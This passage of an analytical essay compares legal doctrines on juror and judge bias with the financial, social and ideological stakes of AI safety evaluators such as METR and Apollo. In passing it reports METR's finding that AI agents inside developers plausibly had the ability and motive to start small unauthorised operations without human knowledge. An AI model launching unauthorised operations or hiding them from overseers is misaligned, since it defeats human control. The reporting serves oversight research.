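Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, dissented on whether the trial was fair. She thought the venue question was close but agreed that the Constitution did not require a move, partly because a city as large and diverse as Houston probably contained enough unaffected people. She objected that the judge had not worked hard enough to find them. By her count, of the 283 prospective jurors who remained after hardship exemptions, about 99 had lost money or a job because of Enron or knew someone who had. About 188 had expressed views suggesting they might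 be inclined to convict. Only 15 had no connection to victims, had not followed the case and showed no sign of hostility.

Most of the individual interviews lasted less than five minutes. In one, a woman said she had lost $50,000 to $60,000 from her retirement account because of Enron's collapse and had previously thought the defendants guilty. After she eventually agreed that she could presume them innocent, the judge declined to remove her for cause, but she did not end up on the jury. Another prospective juror said it would be "tough" to vote for an acquittal and then go back into the community, the pressure Matsch had worried about in Oklahoma. According to Sotomayor, the judge rarely asked about this pressure.

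The majority's best evidence is that the seated jurors had little connection to Enron. The acquittals are less persuasive because, although they show that the jurors distinguished between counts, they do not show that a jury from another city would have convicted Skilling on the same 19. The trial judge also could not have considered the acquittals, since he had to decide on venue before any verdict.

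Sotomayor and Ginsburg also disagreed about whether a local judge can better assess local feeling. Ginsburg thought so, because the judge sees the coverage firsthand and watches the jurors answer. Sotomayor replied that people in the middle of a tumult often lack perspective. Matsch had come to the Oklahoma case from another state. In Houston, the prosecutors had withdrawn because of their office's ties to Enron, but a local judge had stayed.

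### Ratepayers and taxpayers

Much of the potential juror bias in Oklahoma and Houston was emotional, but in the litigation over Washington State's nuclear power plants it was financial. The Washington Public Power Supply System issued bonds to build five plants, then abandoned two and defaulted on the bonds for those two. Bondholders and their trustee sued the system, local utilities, banks and advisers. Much of the jury pool bought power from those utilities and could expect higher bills if the utilities lost.

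The underwriters who had sold the bonds asked for the trial to be held elsewhere. They submitted evidence of how many ratepayers lived in western Washington and what a judgment would cost them. The plaintiffs and the defendants from outside the region supported the request. The local utilities opposed it and produced a survey of 600 residents to show that a fair jury was possible. Their opposition is understandable, since jurors worried about their own electricity bills would have had a reason to favour them.

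Finding a judge was also difficult. All the federal judges of western Washington stepped aside. Their replacement, a judge from Arizona, ordered the case moved, then learned that his father owned bonds for the agency's other projects and withdrew too. A second Arizona judge, William Browning, reviewed the evidence afresh and sent the trial to Tucson. The utilities asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his decision before the trial, and it refused. In *Washington Public Utilities Group v. United States District Court* (1987), Judge Alarcon wrote that a substantial number of potential jurors had a financial interest in the outcome, and that this and the pervasive publicity together were enough to support moving the trial.

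Gross cites this case for a broader claim about suits against towns and cities. If the town loses, it may have to raise taxes or cut services, so all its residents arguably have an interest in the outcome. The case gives limited support to that claim. It concerned electricity rates, and the ruling rested on publicity as well as money. The court also decided only that Browning had not clearly abused his discretion, so a different judge might have kept the trial in Washington without making an error.

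Other courts have resisted the idea. In *In Re Wyoming Tight Sands Antitrust Cases* (1988), a federal district court allowed utility customers to serve as jurors even though a win for the utilities might eventually benefit them. The court reasoned that otherwise a utility could never sue or be sued in any district it served, and citizens could not serve as jurors in cases involving their own local government. In *Los Angeles Memorial Coliseum Commission v. National Football League* (1981), Judge Pregerson similarly refused to move the case out of Los Angeles when the league objected to facing a jury there.

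These decisions are hard to reconcile with the Seventh Circuit's statement that a judge must remove a juror with even a tiny financial interest. If courts applied that rule literally to taxpayers, cities could hardly ever have a jury trial locally. Instead, judges seem to treat a small, uncertain interest that everybody shares as a normal part of living somewhere. Gross quotes a legal treatise that argues the opposite, saying that the cost to each juror may be minimal but the cumulative effect of a jury whose members would all lose from the same verdict "may be devastating". The treatise has a point, because jurors with unrelated small biases may balance one another, but no juror has a reason to object when all twelve lean slightly the same way.

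### Gross's argument for presuming community bias

In a 2013 article, partly a response to *Skilling*, Gross wrote that courts had come to judge local bias almost entirely by the publicity. The article's argument can be set out in four premises.

1. The law conclusively presumes bias in the victims of a crime and in people connected to them, whatever they say about their own fairness.
2. Some crimes, such as terrorist attacks, major frauds and environmental offences, do so much harm in one place that the whole local population has an interest in the outcome.
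3. The presumption that applies to each victim should therefore apply to the whole community.
4. Nobody can rebut a conclusive presumption, so questioning the jurors cannot save a local trial.

Gross concludes that the Constitution requires a change of venue in these cases. This would replace the present approach, in which harm to the community is at most one factor that a judge may consider. The motivation is partly practical, as Gross doubts that judges will move enough trials if they have a choice, because moving a trial is expensive and inconvenient for the judge who orders it and appeals courts almost never overturn a refusal.

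The premise about victims is hard to dispute in the clearest cases. No court would let a survivor of the Oklahoma City bombing serve on McVeigh's jury. But "people connected to victims" is a very broad category, and several federal courts have been reluctant to go much beyond Justice O'Connor's short list of extreme cases. If having a colleague who lost money is enough, the presumption covers many people whom a court would now question individually.

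One objection to the premise about whole communities is that stakes vary within them. Houston is Gross's main example, yet roughly two-thirds of the people in Sotomayor's count did not report that they or anyone they knew had lost money or work. A judge could have presumed bias in the 99 who reported such a loss and still had 184 people left to question. Many of those 184 probably had a low opinion of Skilling, but that is different from having a loss, and courts already have ways to deal with jurors' opinions.

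Oklahoma fits the premise imperfectly. The federal prosecutor's victim assistance unit had identified about 2,200 people affected by the bombing, in a state of more than three million. Most Oklahomans were not victims in the ordinary sense, and Matsch never said they were. After reviewing evidence about the state, he found that they identified with the victims. His order therefore supports moving a trial when a judge finds widespread emotional involvement, but it gives less support to a rule that presumes bias from the amount of harm.

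Even if most people in an area have a strong stake, some may not. Justice Alito made this point in his separate opinion in *Skilling*, writing that the Constitution guarantees an impartial jury, so a defendant whose jurors are impartial has nothing to complain about, however hostile everyone else may be. He also doubted that anyone could say how much hostility is too much. Gross's rule would have the same difficulty, because a judge would have to decide when harm becomes "catastrophic".

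Whether Alito is right depends on how well questioning works, and it works badly on people who don't know they are prejudiced. Careful questioning is much better at finding out whether someone lost a pension than whether they would feel ashamed to acquit. This is the strongest point in Gross's favour, and it applies most clearly where nearly everyone is under the same pressure. In a city of several million, a court can probably avoid the problem by choosing people with no connection to the loss and questioning them for longer than five minutes.

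Local knowledge is another reason to hesitate. The founders valued it, and the local-jury rule was also partly a reaction to Britain's practice of sending accused colonists away for trial. Local knowledge is less useful now that jurors must rely only on the evidence, but the people a crime has harmed still have an interest in seeing the trial, and a town has some claim to judge what happened in it. It therefore seems better to treat harm to the community as strong evidence for moving the trial, and to presume bias only where the stake is both serious and nearly universal.

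### The Chauvin petition

In 2023, lawyers for Derek Chauvin made much the same argument to the Supreme Court. Chauvin was the Minneapolis police officer who knelt on George Floyd for over nine minutes in May 2020, while Floyd lay handcuffed on the street. Floyd died, and the riots that followed led to two deaths and about $500 million in damage. When the trial began the next March, barbed wire, concrete blocks and National Guard troops protected the courthouse. The jury convicted Chauvin of murder in April 2021.

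William Mohrman argued in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* for Chauvin that the jurors had a vested interest in a conviction because they expected an acquittal to start new riots. One prospective juror said they were "terrified" to serve. Another feared that, depending on the trial's outcome, they would be unsafe once their name became public. Mohrman wanted the Court to hold that widespread harm, or the threat of it, creates a presumption of bias that requires a change of venue without any questioning of jurors. This would be a separate constitutional test, as in Gross's article.

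The claim that jurors had a stake in the verdict is in one respect stronger here than in *Skilling*. Enron's victims had already lost their savings, and a conviction would not restore most of that money, whereas the Minneapolis jurors were worried about what their own verdict might cause. But Mohrman was writing as an advocate, and the riots and troops he describes don't establish how many jurors were afraid or whether fear affected their votes. It is also unclear how much moving the trial would have helped. Jurors from elsewhere in Minnesota would have worried less about riots in their own neighborhoods, but they too would have had reason to fear the release of their names, and almost everyone in the country had heard of the case.

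The Minnesota Court of Appeals had already rejected Chauvin's appeal. It found no presumption of prejudice and was satisfied with the trial judge's precautions, which included isolating the jurors during their deliberations and limiting media coverage of earlier hearings. It said the security around the courthouse was there to keep the trial safe. The state's supreme court declined to review that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2023. Declining to hear a case does not settle the legal question, so the Court has neither accepted nor rejected Gross's proposal.

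### The need for a second community

A change of venue works only if another community can do the job and does not share the stake. Denver met both conditions because it had a large jury pool, a suitable courthouse and residents who had watched the bombing from another state. Browning made the same check in Arizona, considering local attitudes to nuclear power and utility rates before he chose Tucson. Some people in a distant place may still have a stake, like the judge who withdrew because of his father's bonds, but Arizona had another judge available.

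Moving a trial does not help when jurors everywhere have a stake in the case. Fraud against the federal government, for example, costs every taxpayer in the country a tiny amount. Courts hold these trials anyway because the interest is too small to worry about. For interests that are both larger and universal, the law has a rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge decide a case when every available judge is equally disqualified.

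Courts can easily find jurors in another community because jurors need no special training. Denver's residents could judge the evidence against McVeigh as well as Oklahoma's could. Far fewer people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them have ties to the same few companies. If a conflict involves only one developer or government, such as shares in the developer or a job with the government, whoever appoints the evaluator may be able to find someone elsewhere without it. But an expert in another country may still depend on the same companies for access and work, or have taken a public position on the same disputes about risk. Excluding everyone in the field would probably remove those conflicts, but it would also exclude most of the people who could carry out the evaluation.

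## The stakes AI experts hold in an AI failure

When an AI system fails in public, the people best qualified to explain the failure may own shares in the developer, hope to work there, or have spent years warning that something similar would happen. Owning shares or hoping for a job favours a lenient finding, which clears the developer or plays down the failure, while having given such warnings favours a severe one.

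| Stake | How it can influence a finding | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The finding may change the price of shares the evaluator owns | Lenient towards that company, severe towards its rivals |
| Fees | A dissatisfied client can hire someone else next time | Usually lenient |
| Model access and computing credits | The developer can withhold what the evaluator needs for future work | Usually lenient |
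| Past or hoped-for employment | The evaluator may feel loyalty or resentment, or want a job | Lenient towards a hoped-for employer, either way towards a former one |
| Donors who own a developer's shares | The donor has less to give if the shares fall, and chooses whom to fund | Lenient towards that developer, unless the donor wants evidence of danger |
| Friendship and family | Criticism may hurt someone the evaluator cares about | Usually lenient, but severe if the friend works for a rival |
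| Published predictions | One result would prove the evaluator right | Towards the prediction |
| Conviction about AI's dangers | The evaluator finds some evidence easier to believe | Severe or lenient, depending on the conviction |

Many of the documented examples come from METR, partly because it publishes detailed disclosures, so METR doesn't necessarily have more conflicts than other evaluators.

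### Shares, fees and jobs

Shares are the easiest stake to prove but can be hard to get rid of. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their equity for some time. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, has written that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner, but she could sell only occasionally, and the company did not let her donate it or give it to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. The pledge removed most of her personal gain, though a donor who cares about the charities might still want the shares to do well.

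Anthropic's IPO has created the same problem on a larger scale. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee who left to join an evaluator before then might be unable to remove their conflict of interest, even if they wanted to.

Fees raise a different problem because they go to the whole organisation, so no one person can resolve the conflict by stepping aside. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, and other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working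 on that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer can still choose another evaluator next time. Koivula and Tlaie note that many evaluators are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, and that relying on regular contracts from a single company can also compromise their independence.

They also warn about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. METR refuses developers' money but recruits from the same pool of researchers, and Barnes has described the pay that AI companies offer as "skyrocketing". Even an evaluator who hasn't applied for a job at a developer may therefore have a lot to gain from staying employable there. This doesn't necessarily favour lenient findings, since a researcher could also impress a future employer by finding something its own staff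 had missed.

Past employment at AI companies is also common. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some former employees may remain loyal to the company, while others may have left because they thought it was reckless.

People who leave one developer also often join another. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he announced his move to Anthropic later that month. Nothing suggests that he criticised OpenAI to get the job, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed that the company had more to do. But if someone in his position judged an OpenAI failure today, a severe finding could win customers for their employer.

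### Access that the developer can withdraw

METR's need for access is the best-documented case of a stake influencing an evaluator's work, because METR has described the effects itself. In early 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the final publication, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its confidential information. The companies could also redact this information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

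METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected both the terms and its later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it may be right that nothing important is missing. But readers can't check this, and a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted the comparisons.

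The companies also give METR many free tokens, the units in which they measure model use. An evaluator could instead buy tokens with a donor's money. Epoch AI, for example, lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. But a donor cannot buy access to an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

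Still, METR does criticise the companies that give it access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic that relied on a staff survey. It concluded that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic did not retaliate in any obvious way, and in October it brought six METR employees into its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, although it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Criticism of this kind evidently doesn't end a relationship, but it is harder to say what would happen if METR concluded that a company should withdraw its main product.

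### Donors with shares in Anthropic

In September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable outside evaluator, Bass (2026) alleged in a widely read post that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Coefficient Giving, had put Anthropic shares now worth over $7 billion into his Good Ventures Foundation. According to Bass, this foundation provided the overwhelming majority of funding for METR and its allies. On this argument, METR would lose its funding if Anthropic failed.

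The stake exists, but its size and holder are less clear. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the allegation, cites a Forbes report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is close to an upper limit. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments into general categories, and Protos did not find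 Anthropic named in it.

The connection to METR has much weaker support. METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, and that METR has since deliberately diversified its funding. METR could have received other money from Coefficient, because its donor list ends with "many others". METR announced about $71 million in new commitments in August 2026, but the list doesn't show how much came from each donor.

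METR has a better-documented link to an Anthropic investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. METR's list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. Neither source establishes how much METR received this way, or whether the money came from Anthropic shares or Tallinn's earlier fortune.

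Coefficient's support for other groups is much easier to confirm. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites records of a $36,566,000 grant to Redwood Research in November 2025. Epoch AI's funding page lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025, before the larger grant of October 2026. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists $3 million from Coefficient in June 2024 and, separately, computing credits from Anthropic. TNW says that Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. The grants therefore show that these groups depend on donors who also own part of Anthropic, but they do not show that Anthropic shares funded the grants.

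TNW reports that Berger told Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defended philanthropic funding by saying that government moves more slowly and that people don't necessarily want developers regulating themselves. These are good reasons for donors to fund evaluators, but they don't resolve the concern about a donor's investments.

A single donor's decisions can greatly affect an organisation's income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 the next year. The filings don't explain the drop, which might only reflect the timing of large grants. An organisation with income this uneven has a reason to keep its main donor satisfied, whatever that donor wants to hear.

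Anthropic's founders and staff could be much larger donors. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which WFTV values at $112 billion based on the share price at the company's stock-market debut. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, saying that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential outside reviewers. The article adds that Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

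Barnes once said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. It is less clear how this rule applies when an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR.

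The reporting on Anthropic's founders and staff documents pledges and forecasts, but no gift from any of them to an evaluator and no donor asking an evaluator to change a finding. None of the founders appears as a donor on METR's list. Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is therefore unsupported. A weaker version of the argument is reasonable, since many safety organisations depend on people who would have less to give if Anthropic's value collapsed. But any one evaluator probably has little incentive to soften its findings, because a single critical report is unlikely to do lasting damage to a company worth over a trillion dollars.

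Donors may have more influence by deciding which evaluators exist. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post about effective altruism (a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety), argues that philanthropic money can produce something like regulatory capture without anyone intending it. An evaluator could be sincere and still owe its position to donors who liked its approach. But this wouldn't necessarily make its findings lenient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI, which grades developers' safety practices and has Tallinn as its primary funder, ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times.

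### Friends and family

AI safety researchers often belong to the same social circles as AI developers' employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees. At the time, METR also worked from a research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the audited company as a conflict.

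Ordinary research policies are narrower. MIT's conflict-of-interest rules (2017) define family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children. This definition would cover Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. MIT's definition would not cover a close friend, a former partner or a flatmate, which are likely to be the most common ties in a young field where people share offices. No public record lists these ties, so whoever appoints an evaluator would have to ask about them.

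### Predictions and convictions

Experts also have a stake in being right. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that one of its researchers published a model that month of when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research and development. A METR research note argues that AI has plausibly more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. METR also reviews Anthropic's official assessments of the risks from automated research, and in May it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

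Researchers who have publicly predicted how fast AI will progress have something to lose by concluding that they were wrong, whether they predicted rapid progress or a stall. But people who study a question inevitably form views on it, and METR may well have been right. Publishing a forecast also lets anyone compare it with later findings.

Experts' broader convictions are harder to determine. METR says humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and says it wants to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. Apollo Research aims to reduce the risk of catastrophically dangerous AI. A person who joins either organisation probably takes these dangers seriously already, and might read an ambiguous result as a warning.

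People who dismiss the danger of AI have strong commitments too. Bass calls the organisations that warn about AI a "Doom Machine" and thinks money from Anthropic's growth sustains it. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, regards Anthropic as one of a group of "AI doomers" slowing progress through regulation, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. An evaluator who shared these views would find it awkward to report that a system was dangerous. Choosing such an evaluator therefore wouldn't remove the bias that comes from strong beliefs, but would make the evaluator more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it.

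### What evaluators can gain from a severe finding

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists and social media reward evaluations that show a new model doing something alarming, which encourages evaluators to look for such results. Leicht says that a behaviour seen in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one seen in half.

A group that exists to detect catastrophic risks would probably find it harder to raise money if it never found any. METR's communications with its supporters offer some indirect evidence of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, opens with the finding that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start small unauthorised operations. In August, METR announced $71 million in commitments in its *Updates*. There is no evidence that the finding caused the commitments, and METR also told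 supporters in the report that agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

A severe finding can help the developer too. Leicht observes that evidence that a model can plan, scheme or hack also implies that it is capable, which supports the company's claims to be building powerful AI. This makes it hard to infer an evaluator's motives from the tone of a report. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking could please the developer's investors as well as its critics, while a report that the developer had ignored its own safety rules would please only the critics.

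Evaluators can also gain from the policies that severe findings encourage. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with organisations that lobby to give evaluations a role in law. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations, when he helped draft the California AI bill SB 1047. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved, but thinks it reduced political support for the bill in the meantime.

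### Three ways for everyone to have a stake

People sometimes object that nobody can be neutral about AI because everyone has a stake in it. This can mean that everyone is a potential victim, that everyone works in the industry, or that a failure reflects on everyone's field. Each of these has quite different consequences for choosing evaluators.

If AI could cause a catastrophe, every evaluator is a potential victim, but that is not grounds for finding implied or inferable bias. Courts tolerate small and uncertain interests that everyone shares, such as a taxpayer's interest in a suit against the city. People threatened by a catastrophe have far more at stake than the taxpayer, but they mainly need the finding to be correct. They would suffer if an evaluator wrongly cleared a dangerous system, and they would lose something if an evaluator wrongly condemned a useful one. People who fear the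 first mistake more may lean towards severity. However, exposure to the danger hardly varies between candidates, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Bias should be presumed when an evaluator is an actual victim. For example, a Hugging Face employee asked to judge the agents that attacked the company would be in much the same position as a crime victim.

Not all AI experts work in the industry, and the most useful distinctions are between their ties to it, which vary widely. As under the jury rules, the developer's employees and shareholders fall under implied bias, and a job applicant falls under inferable bias. Inferable bias also covers an employee of a rival, or an evaluator that relies on the developer for access. METR's record supports treating access this way, because its need for good relations affected what it published but did not stop it from criticising Anthropic. Someone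 who left the industry years ago and kept no shares may fit neither category. An appointer can check most of these ties against contracts, shareholdings and funding records.

A failure may also reflect badly on the whole field, because the public will ask why the experts didn't prevent it. A general concern for the field's reputation is too vague to support a finding of presumed or inferable bias. But an evaluator who tested the same system before release and found no problem would be judging their own work, and might prefer to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the failure. That evaluator is close enough to being a witness in the case to justify presuming bias. An expert who publicly predicted the failure is more like the critic who called a model dangerous in print, so inferable bias is more appropriate. These differences can help in selecting evaluators, and many of them are visible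 in past reports and articles.

Almost all professional evaluators also stand to gain work if people conclude from a failure that developers need regular outside assessment, which METR recommends for the whole industry. Since they share this interest, it can't help an appointer choose between them.

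## What the law does when no disinterested judge or expert exists

An interest that all evaluators share could still make them all unfit to judge. Courts have faced this problem in disputes that affect every judge in the country, where moving the case to another court would not help.

### A pay dispute that affected every federal judge

The leading American example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce federal judges' pay while they are in office. In four consecutive years from 1976, Congress stopped or reduced pay rises that judges and other senior officials were due under an automatic formula. Thirteen trial judges sued the government on behalf of all the federal judges affected.

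A federal statute required judges to step aside from any case in which they had a financial interest. Normally another judge takes over, and if too few Supreme Court justices can sit, the Chief Justice can send some appeals to a lower court. Neither solution worked here, because every judge who could have taken the case had an interest in the result. The trial court partly avoided the problem by giving the first lawsuit, about the first two years, to a judge who had joined the bench too recently to have missed those pay rises. But he also heard the second lawsuit, about the later years, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had an interest in the outcome.

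The justices decided the case themselves under the rule of necessity. They traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because the law provided no way to appoint anyone else. They also quoted the jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote that a judge with a personal interest should not take part if he can avoid it, but "not only may but must do so if the case cannot be heard otherwise". If every judge had withdrawn, no court could have heard the parties or answered a constitutional question for the public.

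The judges won on two of the four years. The Court held that Congress could cancel a pay rise before it took effect but not afterwards. In the first year, the President had signed the law on the day a 4.8% rise began, so the judges could keep that rise. Anyone can check the dates on which the ruling depends, though the split result doesn't prove that the justices weren't influenced by their own pay. The government, which stood to lose money, had also agreed that the justices could hear the case.

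The rule applies only when everyone with the authority to decide has a disqualifying interest, the law offers no substitute, and refusing to decide would deprive someone of a decision they are entitled to. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States*, from a later dispute over judges' pay, shows how a substitute can be missing. The government wanted to overturn a 1920 Supreme Court decision, and only the Supreme Court could do that. The judges' interest may still bias them, but the rule accepts that risk because the alternative is no decision.

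### Optometrists judging their competitors

A whole professional group can be disqualified from judging a case in which it has a stake. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's Board of Optometry, whose members were all in private practice and all belonged to the Alabama Optometric Association. The association had accused optometrists of unprofessional conduct for working for a company, Lee Optical. The board, which was to hear the charges, first sued the company in state court and won an order stopping it from practising optometry. It then revived the charges against the employees.

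The employees asked a federal court to stop the board. That court found that the board had prejudged the case by bringing its own lawsuit, and that its members had an indirect financial interest. Companies employed half of Alabama's optometrists, so barring those optometrists could have sent a lot of business to independent practices. The Supreme Court agreed that this interest could disqualify the board, but sent the case back because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile ruled that optometrists were allowed to work for a corporation.

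The board would have had a weak case for necessity, even though it could have argued that only optometrists understand optometry and that every optometrist in Alabama had a stake on one side or the other. A state that creates a licensing board can change who sits on it, and a state court had already shown that it could hear a dispute of this kind.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this protection in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), upholding a Texas law meant to secure a board that would administer the state's optometry rules faithfully. Rogers, an optometrist, had a right to an impartial hearing if the board disciplined him, but he could not challenge its fairness in general because it had not brought a disciplinary proceeding against him. An interested group may therefore help run a profession even if its members could not fairly judge a particular competitor.

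### One judge's lawsuit and his colleagues' interest

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986) concerned Alabama Supreme Court justices who had very different stakes in a case they had decided. Aetna had offered to pay about $1,650 of Margaret Lavoie's $3,028 bill for a 23-day hospital stay. She and her husband sued Aetna for refusing to pay in full, and a jury awarded them $3.5 million in punitive damages. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. The largest punitive award it had previously upheld was $100,000.

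Justice Embry wrote the Alabama court's opinion while he was suing another insurer, Blue Cross, over similar refusals to pay. The opinion strengthened his own lawsuit, which Blue Cross later settled by paying him $30,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that his interest was "direct, personal, substantial, [and] pecuniary" and threw out the decision. It did not need to find that the interest had influenced him. Embry had also expressed frustration with insurers, but the Court said this general hostility was not enough to disqualify him.

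Aetna wanted Embry's colleagues disqualified as well. Embry had sued Blue Cross on behalf of all Alabama state employees with the same insurance, apparently including every justice on his court. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because any gain to the other justices was slight and speculative. No court had yet allowed the lawsuit to proceed for the whole group, and nothing suggested that the other justices had known about it when they first ruled. Two of them had since asked to be left out of the lawsuit. The Court noted that Aetna's argument might disqualify every judge in Alabama, in which case the rule of necessity might let them all sit anyway.

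The Court also declined to hold that the Constitution disqualifies a judge for "the slightest pecuniary interest". This is more lenient than the Seventh Circuit's rule that a juror with even a tiny financial interest must be disqualified. The difference is easier to justify given that a court can usually call another juror but has far fewer judges.

### What separates these cases

| | Federal judges in *Will* | The board in *Gibson* | Embry in *Lavoie* | Embry's colleagues |
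|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | Several years' pay rises | Possible business from half the state's optometrists | A $30,000 settlement | Slight, if anything |
| Directness | The ruling would settle their pay | Indirect, through less competition | The ruling helped his pending lawsuit | Dependent on a lawsuit that might never have included them |
| Who shared it | All federal judges | Independent optometrists | Embry, as the person pursuing the lawsuit | Other state employees with the same insurance |
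| Substitute | None | The state could have used other deciders | Alabama law allowed special justices | Not needed |
| Result | They could decide | Disqualified | Disqualified | They could decide |

The judges in *Will* had a serious interest but could sit because nobody could replace them, whereas Embry's colleagues could sit because their interest was too small and uncertain to require a replacement. People who say that a stake is harmless because everyone has it are treating the lack of a replacement as if it made the interest small.

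*Gibson* also shows that an indirect interest can be disqualifying, even when many colleagues share it. An appointer should therefore first assess how large and direct a stake is and, if it is serious, find out whether anyone without it could do the work. The number of people who share the stake matters mainly because it affects the chance of finding a substitute.

### Waivers for scientific advisers

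Government agencies have a similar problem when they need scientific advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. Many of the scientists who know the field have worked for the drug's maker (the sponsor) or for a competitor.

The FDA can issue waivers that allow some advisers with conflicts of interest to serve. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that in 2006 the agency could waive an interest if it was not substantial enough to be likely to affect the adviser's work, or if the need for the adviser's services outweighed it. The first ground resembles the Supreme Court's treatment of Embry's colleagues. The second resembles the rule of necessity but is easier to satisfy, because the FDA only has to weigh the need against the conflict, whereas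 in *Will* there was no other judge.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use a test closer to necessity. They may appoint someone with a relevant conflict if they determine that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. "Unavoidable" is a better standard than "outweighed" because the appointer must first look for someone else.

Strictly excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a committee without the knowledge it needs. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, mention a meeting about the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar that was held without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

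### How advisers with financial ties voted

Lurie and colleagues also studied whether such ties affect votes, using transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the agency excluded members in only about 1% of cases. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had taken a side by threatening to sue the FDA for better disclosure.

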